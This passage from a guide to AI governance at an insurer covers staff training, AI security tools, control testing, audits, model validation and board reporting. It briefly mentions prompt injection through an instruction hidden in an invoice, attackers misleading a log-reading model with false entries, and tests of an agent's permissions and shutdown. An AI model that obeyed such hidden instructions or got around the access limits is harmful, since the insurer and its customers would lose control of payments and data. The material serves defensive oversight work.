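The summary of SecAI+ is based on Knowt's *CompTIA SecAI+ Certification Exam Objectives*, a set of shared study notes, so candidates should check it against CompTIA's own syllabus. A certificate from this list is reasonable evidence that someone has studied the subject, but much weaker evidence that they could find the cause of a fault such as four identical account numbers.

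No published trial appears to compare how well certified and uncertified staff defend AI systems. Most of the evidence on training is opinion. Nearly all the managers in ISC2's training survey thought their programmes were keeping up, and 45% of Bromiley's respondents put user awareness training among their three most effective defences against AI-enabled attacks. But people can enjoy a course and feel more confident afterwards without performing any better. Bromiley also found that 64% of organisations had a programme to prepare staff for AI, but that the programmes emphasised access to learning more than the needs of the job.

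Measured results are scarcer and mostly come from other fields. In the Pakistani trial described under human review, physicians who had received AI training still scored lower when given flawed advice, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Cisco advises workers to insist on lab practice as well as theory, which is sensible, but its report does not compare the two.

The insurer can run a small comparison itself. It could pick 20 employees who handle payments, train a random ten, and then give each of the 20 people 20 proposals, five of them planted frauds. Suppose the trained group finds 35 of its 50 frauds and the untrained group finds 25. The gain is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 39 if every find is independent. The real uncertainty is larger, because one or two people who are very good at spotting fraud could account for much of the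 difference. The insurer would need to repeat the exercise with more people, and again six months later to see whether the benefit lasts. It can train the other ten afterwards so that they don't miss out.

### AI tools as a substitute for staff

Some boards will hope to buy software instead of investing in people. In May 2026, Cisco, which sells security products, asked 8,000 security leaders to choose up to three areas for investment over the next two years. It reported that 36% chose AI-powered defence and 25% chose people.

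Bromiley's survey is the best recent source on how such tools perform in practice. The share of respondents actively using AI in security rose from 50% in 2025 to 78% in 2026. All 536 respondents had confirmed that their organisations were using AI or planning to, so the 78% does not apply to organisations in general. Only 27% described their deployment as mature and part of daily operations, and 21% were still experimenting.

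The share of practitioners who reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats also rose, from 45% to 63%. Common complaints were false alarms, trouble recognising new kinds of threat, and confident answers that were wrong. More people were using the tools for more things, so the rise doesn't show that the tools got worse. According to SANS, fourteen technology companies sponsored the survey, including Google and Microsoft. They are unlikely to have wanted this result, which makes it somewhat more believable.

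Bromiley also asked respondents how often an AI security tool had steered their team in the wrong direction over the past 12 months. Of those surveyed, 32% said never, 23% said one to five times, 20% said six to ten times, and 22% said more than ten times. These counts are hard to interpret without knowing how often each team used its tool. Twenty bad answers in a year would be a failure rate of 0.4% for a team that asked 5,000 questions and 40% for one that asked 50.

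The most common measure of success was time and money saved, which 45% of teams tracked, while only 25% tracked the share of real threats that the AI caught. Time saved doesn't show whether a tool catches threats, because a tool that ignored every alert would also save a great deal of time. The 41% of teams that run AI analysis in parallel with their older systems are better placed to notice threats the AI misses.

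As a substitute for staff, AI at most takes over some tasks. When Bromiley asked where respondents trusted AI to decide without a person, 49% named classifying threats but only 30% named confirming that a threat was real. The SANS Institute reports that 49% of organisations in the workforce survey had cut the time spent on manual analysis, while 16% had cut staff. How a team uses the tools may matter as much as which ones it buys. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), a sponsor's summary, reports that 79% of security operations centres used AI tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. Without such a workflow, each analyst presumably decides when to trust the tools' output.

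At the insurer, an AI tool could even increase the staff's work. The AI judge in the monitoring example reads all 10,000 claims and flags 356 in a normal week. Checking those flags at six minutes each takes 35.6 hours, or 1.1 people, on top of the weekly random sample. Handlers would find about 160 wrong scores a week this way, compared with about four in the sample of 200, which may be much better for customers.

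The tools also need protecting. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that a model which reads security logs could leak them or be misled by false entries from an attacker. It recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as adding background information to alerts that an analyst will check anyway. Hobbs's team could do that this month. She should not let the tool close alerts by itself until she knows how many real ones it would have closed.

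### Where future experts will come from

Security analysts traditionally start by sorting alerts. Most alerts are harmless, and after a few thousand an analyst knows what normal activity looks like and notices anything unusual. AI tools are good at this repetitive work, so people who start now may never learn to tell when the AI is wrong.

When ISC2 (2025) surveyed 436 of its members in May 2025, 52% thought AI would reduce the need for entry-level staff, while 31% thought it would create new kinds of junior role or increase demand. ISC2 posted the survey on its members' web pages, so it reached people who already had careers. One respondent to Bromiley's survey described treating AI as "a digital intern" whose work the team checks. The respondent worried that a team that stopped practising would lack the skills to take over when the AI failed.

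Junior work may change rather than disappear. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double* (2026), which covers the Cisco report, describes analysts moving from sorting alerts to less technical and more "human" work. This may be true of current analysts, but it is less convincing for beginners, because judging an AI's conclusions is harder than sorting alerts, and experienced analysts developed their judgement by sorting them. Cisco also wants colleges to prepare students for entry-level jobs that already assume skill with AI agents, which raises the requirements for a first job.

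A better reply is that AI can speed up learning if employers use it that way. The SANS Institute quotes Jay Bhalodia of Microsoft, who sees the danger in automating the tasks people learn from instead of accelerating them. A beginner with an AI tutor might learn in one year what used to take three. The SANS report doesn't measure this, and the research on fluent AI help, described in the section on human review, gives some reason to doubt it.

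Neither reply deals with employers' incentive to avoid training people. If the insurer spends three years training a beginner, a bank can hire that person away for a slightly higher salary. Each employer therefore saves money by letting others do the training, and all of them end up competing for the same few senior people. Public funding or industry-wide training could help. SANS Institute describes a national programme run by Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, which has trained more than 22,000 people since 2020.

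A single employer can at least make junior work useful enough to justify its cost. Hobbs could have a junior analyst assess 20 randomly chosen alerts a day without seeing the AI tool's verdict, then review the disagreements with a senior colleague. At ten minutes each, the alerts would take nearly 17 hours a week, about half the analyst's time. The analyst would learn the trade, and the insurer would be able to compare the tool's conclusions with a person's independent findings, which most teams in Bromiley's survey cannot do. The senior colleague is needed to judge the disagreements because a beginner will often be wrong.

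### An organisation with no security team

An insurance broker with 30 employees, an outside IT contractor and no security staff cannot do any of this staffing. Such a firm might use one AI tool to draft emails and another to read invoices and enter them in its accounts.

Bromiley quotes Chris Cochran of SANS, who recommends five steps for organisations at an early stage: name an owner, list the AI tools, write a one-page policy, brief the team and reassess in 90 days. This is one expert's advice, with no trial behind it, but it is cheap. The broker would need a few more safeguards for days when something goes wrong:

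- *An owner and a deputy.* The office manager keeps the list of tools and can cancel any of them. The deputy has the same passwords and knows where the list is.
- *One page of rules.* It names the approved tools, forbids putting medical or bank details into any other, and says whom to tell after a mistake.
- *No power to move money.* The invoice tool can prepare a payment, but two people approve it through the bank's own system. Changes of bank details need a phone call to a number already on file.
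- *Basic protection.* Every account uses multifactor authentication, and software updates install automatically.
- *A regular check.* Once a month, the owner compares 20 of the invoice tool's entries with the original invoices and looks at who still has access.
- *Help arranged in advance.* The owner has a printed sheet with phone numbers for the bank, the IT contractor and a firm that handles security incidents. Some cyber insurance policies include such a firm.

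The owner might need three days to set this up and two hours a week after that. Most of the work needs no security expertise, though the IT contractor should set up the accounts and show both people how to disconnect each tool.

Under this arrangement, nobody watches for attacks at night, nobody on the staff can test a tool for prompt injection, and a check of 20 entries will miss rare errors. The broker has to compensate by limiting what its tools can do. Cisco quotes its engineer Omar Santos, who advises companies to pick a single workflow and give an agent narrow scope, real authority and a named owner. The broker should follow the advice on scope and ownership but not give the agent real authority. If a supplier offers it an agent that pays invoices overnight, it should decline until somebody is available to stop the agent at night.

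## Checking that oversight works

Auditors distinguish a control that exists from one that works. A policy, a rota or a list of the agent's permissions is evidence that a control exists. To find out whether it works, somebody has to give it something to catch or stop, and record the result. For example, the broker's office manager has a printed sheet of emergency phone numbers, but nobody knows whether the numbers work until somebody dials them. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, describes assurance in its framework for examiners as evidence that the controls on an AI system continue to operate effectively.

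Many organisations have an AI policy but no evidence from testing. IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* reports that 66% of CISOs had a dedicated AI policy, but 71% had not tested their AI systems. An IANS press release (2026) describes the missing tests more narrowly as adversarial tests, in which testers imitate attackers. Policies may be less common in other organisations, since ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* found that only 38% of organisations had a formal AI policy.

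Help Net Security's *AI compliance issues hit 2 in 5 large companies* (2026) describes a Sapio Research survey of 1,000 senior leaders, in which 40% of large companies had an AI-related compliance or governance problem within a year. When a company adds AI to a process designed around people, work can pass between software and staff without any record, so an auditor cannot reconstruct the decision later.

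### Five controls and their tests

The insurer can test each of its main controls for a few days' work a quarter.

| Control | Evidence that it exists | Test of whether it works | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI inventory | A list with an owner for each system | Search for systems missing from the list | An unlisted system holds customer data |
| Access limits | The agent's approved permissions | Use the agent's account to try to exceed them | An attempt succeeds, or fails without raising an alert |
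| Monitoring | A dashboard and written thresholds | Plant enough wrong scores to cross a threshold | Nobody acts on the alert in the time allowed |
| Human review | Named and trained approvers | Plant harmful proposals among the real ones | Approvers catch fewer than the insurer assumed |
| Incident response | A plan and a rota | Time an unannounced shutdown | A connected system still accepts the agent's credentials after 15 minutes |

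#### The inventory

A complete inventory of AI agents is unusual. In a survey of 300 decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, only 18% said their security team had formally listed and approved every AI agent that could act by itself (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI security incidents cost large firms millions, study finds*).

No search finds everything, but the insurer can use two separate searches to estimate how many systems both missed. Suppose the security team finds 20 AI systems in the network data, the finance team finds 15 in the purchasing records, and 12 systems are on both lists. The finance team has found 12 of the security team's 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the systems, the total is 15 ÷ 0.60 = 25. The two teams have found 23 different systems between them, so about two have yet to be found.

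Biologists use this method to count fish in a lake. It assumes that being on one list doesn't make a system more likely to be on the other. That isn't quite true here, because paid tools on company laptops tend to appear on both lists, while free tools on personal phones tend to appear on neither. So the insurer should treat the estimate of two as a minimum.

#### Access limits

The tester should use the agent's account in the live system, because a test copy may have different settings, and work with dummy customer records. The tester might try to open a file without an open request, send a €501 refund to a single approver, edit the agent's log and log in with an expired credential. The tester should also try something the agent is allowed to do. If that fails too, the account may be broken, and the refusals don't show that the controls work.

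One test should use prompt injection, such as an instruction hidden in an invoice, even if managers worry more about other attacks. Cognizant's *Cybersecurity's new AI baseline* (2026), which polled 201 security leaders at US organisations, found that the threats these leaders ranked lowest, including prompt injection, had the highest incident rates.

#### Monitoring and review

A test of monitoring has to cover every step from a wrong score to a person acting on it. The risk team could add 20 dummy claims with wrong scores to one week's sample of 200. Even if handlers overlook a fifth of them, they will find about 16, twice the number that should trigger an alert. If no warning reaches Karen Stead, the insurer can trace where the process failed.

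Human review needs a slower test, because fifty harmful proposals in a single morning would put the approvers on their guard. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images to see whether the screeners notice them. The insurer could similarly plant 60 harmful proposals over a quarter, about one each working day. The payment system must recognise the planted proposals and hold them, so that no money is paid if an approver accepts one.

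If approvers catch 51 of the 60 planted proposals, the catch rate is 85%, and the true rate could plausibly be between 74% and 92%. The insurer should tell staff that it runs such tests, without saying when. It should not discipline anyone for missing a planted proposal, because approvers would then protect themselves by refusing anything slightly unusual.

#### Response

The shutdown test should measure the time until the last connected system refuses the agent's credentials, because the agent may still have an open session after the security team disables its account. The insurer can then ask for a list of every customer file the agent opened that day. In a survey by the security company Kiteworks, half of the organisations could not produce a complete record of their AI systems' data access within one business day.

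### Audits that come too late

APRA found that the firms it reviewed relied on samples taken at a single point in time and few continuously checked for drift, bias or failed controls. APRA considers one-off samples a poor fit for models that learn, adapt and get worse over time.

Suppose the insurer's auditors examine 25 of the agent's payments every March, and this year they find nothing wrong. With a sample that small, the failure rate could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. If the supplier replaces the model in April, the result applies to a system the insurer no longer runs, and the next audit is eleven months away. The weekly check of 200 claims also covers only a sample, but it is frequent enough that the insurer would see a change within weeks.

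Software can run some checks automatically every day because they have definite answers. It can compare the agent's actual permissions with those in the inventory, confirm that every system owner still works for the company, and raise an alert if a log stops arriving. A handler still has to judge whether a claim deserved its score.

APRA also found that many internal audit and risk teams lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI, especially agents, automated decisions and code written with AI. Their checks often lagged behind the rollout of these systems. An auditor without these skills can confirm that an approver accepted a refund, but cannot trace what the agent did beforehand. APRA expects both kinds of team to be able to assess AI systems independently. At the insurer, the auditors would need direct access to the logs, a test copy of the agent and somebody who can search millions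 of entries. They could hire an outside specialist who doesn't work for the company that installed the agent.

Separate audits can also miss a problem that none of them covers. For example, the security auditor checks how the agent logs in, the privacy auditor checks what data it stores, and the finance auditor samples payments above €1,000. A series of false €450 invoices would pass all three audits. APRA criticises this kind of fragmented assurance and expects firms to combine their checks on security, data, model performance, privacy and conduct.

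### How banks validate models

Before a bank relies on a model to price loans or predict losses, specialists who did not build it usually check it, a process called model validation. The current US guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. On 17 April 2026, it replaced the 2011 guidance. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

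The guidance covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. The insurer is not a bank, but it could validate its claims assistant in the same way if the assistant is an ordinary statistical model. Validation has three parts:

- *Conceptual soundness.* The validator examines the model's design, assumptions and data. For the claims assistant, they might ask why the age of a roof affects the score, and whether the supplier's data included a bad winter.
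- *Outcomes analysis.* The validator compares the model's outputs with what happened. Last year's scores can go beside the final settlements and the results of appeals.
- *Ongoing monitoring.* The bank watches for changes in customers, products or markets that make the model less reliable.

The validator must know enough to find faults, be independent enough to report them, and have enough influence to get them corrected. The Federal Reserve calls this "effective challenge". The third requirement is easy to neglect. If the insurer's validator reports a bias in the scores but the claims department can ignore the report, the bias may go uncorrected.

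Internal audit checks that the validators are rigorous and that the bank follows its policies, usually without repeating the validation. A bank that uses a supplier's model may never see the code or the training data, but it should still learn how the model works and compare the model's results with real outcomes.

In urgent cases, a bank may also use a model before validation if it tells users about the limitations and adds suitable controls. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can act on unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

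#### Where generative AI strains the method

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because both are new and changing rapidly. The guidance would therefore not cover the insurer's payment agent even if the insurer were a bank.

Each part of validation is harder with such an agent. Its language model has no short list of assumptions to examine, and the developer may not disclose the training data. The Federal Reserve accepts comparison with other models as a substitute for some theoretical checks, but language models often make the same errors. Outcomes analysis works best when a model predicts a number that later turns out right or wrong, but an agent carries out a series of steps, and the validator has to decide which are acceptable. Monitoring is harder because each model update makes the earlier validation out of date.

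The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by more than 100 experts, also concluded that testing before release had become less reliable, according to IBM's *What a new global AI safety report means for enterprise* (2026). Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's responsible AI work, told IBM's interviewer that failures now tend to occur between components rather than inside one model. If she is right, it makes more sense to test the whole system in a particular use than to test the model alone. The insurer would test the payment agent with its actual instructions, permissions, approval screen and approvers, and repeat the test when any of these changed.

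The OCC's framework for examiners, published on 4 November 2026, covers some of what the April guidance left out. It bases risk on the consequences of failure, how much the system can do alone and how closely people oversee it. A simple program that can start payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) names payment agents among the uses that may receive closer attention. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, banks should consider testing their controls, keeping enough records to reconstruct important AI actions, and preparing to suspend a system or reverse what it did.

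The framework creates no new requirements, and banks do not have to assess themselves against it. US agencies were already asking banks similar questions about how they limit, audit and shut down AI agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. The details may change again, because OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised a public consultation on banks' use of generative and agentic AI, and the FDIC is consulting on its technology examinations, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

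### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A supplier may offer the insurer a certificate instead of access to its systems. The best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI.

A certification company first reads the organisation's documents, then interviews staff and examines a sample of records. It checks whether the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assessed the risks of its AI and the effects on people, trained its staff, audited itself and corrected the faults it found. An annex lists 38 controls. The organisation can leave some out if it gives reasons, and it records its choices in a statement of applicability. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

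The standard sets no maximum error rate, and a certificate doesn't establish that any particular AI system is accurate, fair or secure. The insurer could be certified while its approvers missed 15% of harmful proposals, provided it measured the problem and dealt with it under its own rules. The certificate still has some value, because a competent certifier should object if the insurer had set a limit on wrong payments and never counted them.

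A supplier's certificate might cover the office that builds its chatbot but not the team that builds the payment agent, so the insurer should ask for the exact scope, the statement of applicability, the date of the last audit and the name of the body that accredited the certifier. Accreditation matters because organisations choose and pay their own certifiers, which gives certifiers a reason to be lenient. A certificate also doesn't prove compliance with the EU's AI Act.

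### A quarterly report for the board

The insurer's board doesn't need the results of every test. Peter Lowe, the accountable executive, could give it one page like this each quarter. The figures are invented.

| Measure, quarter to 30 September 2026 | Result | Limit | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known AI systems whose owner confirmed the role this quarter | 22 of 23 | All | Internal audit |
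| AI systems missing from the inventory | 3 found; at least 2 more likely | None with customer data | Security and finance |
| Attempts to exceed the agent's permissions that failed | 39 of 40 | All | Outside testers |
| Wrong claims scores in the weekly samples | 57 of 2,600 (2.2%) | 4% | Risk team |
| Planted harmful proposals that approvers caught | 51 of 60 (85%) | At least 90% | Internal audit |
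| Real harmful proposals that approvers refused | 40 | None set | Risk team |
| Wrong payments confirmed | 7 | 10 | Finance |
| Time to revoke all the agent's access | 14 minutes, at 2 a.m. on a Sunday | 15 minutes | Internal audit |
| Repairs more than 30 days late | 1 | None | Internal audit |

Below the table, Lowe should explain each result outside its limit and ask for any decision he needs. This quarter he might report that the agent had access to closed customer files until the security team removed it, and request funding for another approver.

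The board can also check the figures against one another. If approvers catch 85% of harmful proposals and refused 40 real ones, they probably missed about 40 × 15 ÷ 85 ≈ 7, which matches the seven wrong payments counted. If they had refused 170, they would have missed about 30, so a count of seven would mean that most of the wrong payments had gone unnoticed.

The agreement is only approximate, because the true catch rate could be anywhere from 74% to 92%. The approvers could therefore have missed between 4 and 14 proposals, so the board can't be certain that it stayed within its limit of ten. The calculation also assumes that the planted proposals were as hard to spot as the real ones.

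#### How people can game the measures

Some employees in another Sapio survey admitted that they used AI only to satisfy a company mandate. Help Net Security points out that figures for AI use can therefore overstate how much work the AI does. Staff can improve most of the figures in the board's report just as easily, without improving the oversight:

- *Owners.* A department can name one busy manager as the owner of everything. The auditors should ask a few owners what their system can reach and when they last changed it.
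- *Missing systems.* The easiest way to find none is to stop looking, so the report should say which records the teams searched.
- *Failed attempts.* Testers can repeat the attempts that failed last quarter. Somebody who doesn't run the agent should choose some new ones.
- *Wrong scores.* Checkers who see the assistant's score first will agree with it more often. The risk team can hide the score until they have recorded their own.
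- *Planted proposals.* A spelling mistake in every fake letter, or a quiet warning to the approvers, will raise the catch rate. The auditors should keep the timing secret and copy frauds that previously got through.
- *Refused proposals.* An approver can label an innocent mistake as harmful, which makes the team look vigilant. The risk team should re-examine a sample of refusals.
- *Wrong payments.* The payments team can leave complaints unresolved until the quarter ends. Listing open complaints beside the confirmed cases exposes this.
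- *Time to revoke access.* Someone can warn the duty manager, or stop the clock when the first system refuses the agent. The auditors should run the clock themselves.
- *Late repairs.* Managers can extend the deadline or close a fault by writing a new policy. The report should count from the original deadline, and a fault should stay open until it passes a new test.

The insurer should keep these measures out of managers' bonuses, because the board can't rely on a figure like the 85% catch rate if someone loses money by reporting it.

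### Whether better governance means fewer incidents

These tests can show whether controls work at one insurer. Most of the surveys that appear to offer broader evidence did not measure whether well-governed organisations suffer less harm from AI.

*AI risk is not just a technology problem* (Sandle, 2026), published in Digital Journal on 28 August, presents new research as evidence that leadership matters more than controls. The research is probably *CISO Perspectives on AI Risk*, which IANS and Artico Search released two days earlier under a headline that drew the same contrast.

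IANS and Artico surveyed 113 CISOs in April and May 2026. Those with mature AI security programmes rated their present risk at 3.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.8 for those with immature programmes. CISOs who were optimistic about the next 24 months differed from pessimists by only 12 percentage points on security maturity, but the gaps were larger on leadership understanding and ownership. Among optimists, 80% said senior leaders had a fair or good understanding of AI risk and 74% reported clear ownership of AI governance, compared with 48% and 40% of pessimists.

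The Digital Journal headline therefore fits the findings on confidence but not those on present risk, for which maturity was the strongest predictor. The headline on IANS's web page, *AI Controls Reduce Risk. Organizational Readiness Builds Confidence* (2026), is more balanced, but its first half also goes too far because the survey recorded how much risk CISOs perceived, and the same people rated their own programmes. Somebody who has spent two years building controls may feel safer whether or not the controls work.

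The sample is also small. If it had split evenly into optimists and pessimists, chance could move each gap by up to about 18 points. The survey is fair evidence that confident CISOs report better-informed leaders, but weak evidence that leadership matters more than maturity. One line of the press release must be wrong. It says 41% of optimists and 9% of pessimists have understaffed teams and calls this a 38-point gap, but the difference is 32 points. The figures would also make more sense for fully staffed teams.

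Other surveys did count incidents. The consultancy Kroll found that 89% of organisations with very low cyber maturity had experienced AI-related security incidents, compared with 54% of those with very high maturity. In Cognizant's poll, 83% of organisations had an AI-related incident within two years. Among those best at any one basic measure, such as detection or fixing weaknesses, the figure was between 67% and 78%.

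Counts of reported incidents depend on how many a company notices. Suppose one company has ten incidents and detects three, while a better-run company has five and detects four. The second company reports more incidents despite having half as many. Cognizant uses this argument to explain why organisations whose security is led by a CISO reported the most incidents. The argument is plausible, but it applies equally to Cognizant's other comparisons. The poll may therefore overstate how many incidents companies with good detection suffered relative to companies with poor detection.

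Kroll's gap could understate the benefit of good security if mature organisations detect more incidents, or overstate it if organisations rate their own maturity lower after an incident. Company size could also affect the gap, since large companies may differ from small ones in both maturity and the number of AI systems that can fail. IBM's study of breached companies left similar questions open. Kroll and Cognizant both sell security services, so they gain if readers take these differences as proof that controls pay for themselves.

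Three further surveys provide less evidence than their headlines suggest. Proofpoint reports that half of organisations had AI incidents despite having security controls, but it has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the controls helped. Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA and Google Cloud Study Finds Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor* links comprehensive policies to earlier use of AI agents (46%, against 25% with partial guidelines), but using agents earlier doesn't mean using them more safely, and it gives an organisation more systems to protect. Kiteworks found a large gap in "readiness" between organisations with strong and weak controls, but its readiness index combines the scores for those same controls, so a gap was almost inevitable.

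A better study would count harm the same way at every company, for example by planting identical errors. It would also introduce a control at different times in different places, so that researchers could compare similar teams with and without it. The insurer could try this by giving its new approval screen to half of the approvers for the first two months.

### External audits the law requires

The insurer is probably not legally required to hire an outside auditor for its claims assistant or payment agent. Illinois SB 315, California's auditor registry and the voluntary White House accord concern companies that develop AI.

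The clearest exception for deployers is in New York City. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a law on employers that use automated tools to make or substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions. They must obtain an independent bias audit no more than a year before using the tool, and publish a summary of it. An insurer that used AI to screen job applicants for a New York office might need such an audit, but it would not need one for its claims assistant.

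Financial firms have broader duties to test their technology, and these can cover AI. Under DORA, auditors with enough technical knowledge and independence must review how most EU financial firms manage technology risk. These firms must also test the systems that support critical or important functions at least once a year. Regulators select some firms for more realistic attack tests, normally every three years. Internal staff can do much of this work if they are independent enough. In Australia, CPS 234 requires regulated firms to test their security controls systematically. Their internal auditors must review the design and operation of those controls, including any that suppliers run.

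Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require certain deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use and notify the authorities. These deployers include public bodies and companies that use AI to price life or health insurance. They carry out the assessment themselves, and the Act does not generally require deployers to hire an outside auditor, so an insurer that wants an independent opinion will have to ask for one.
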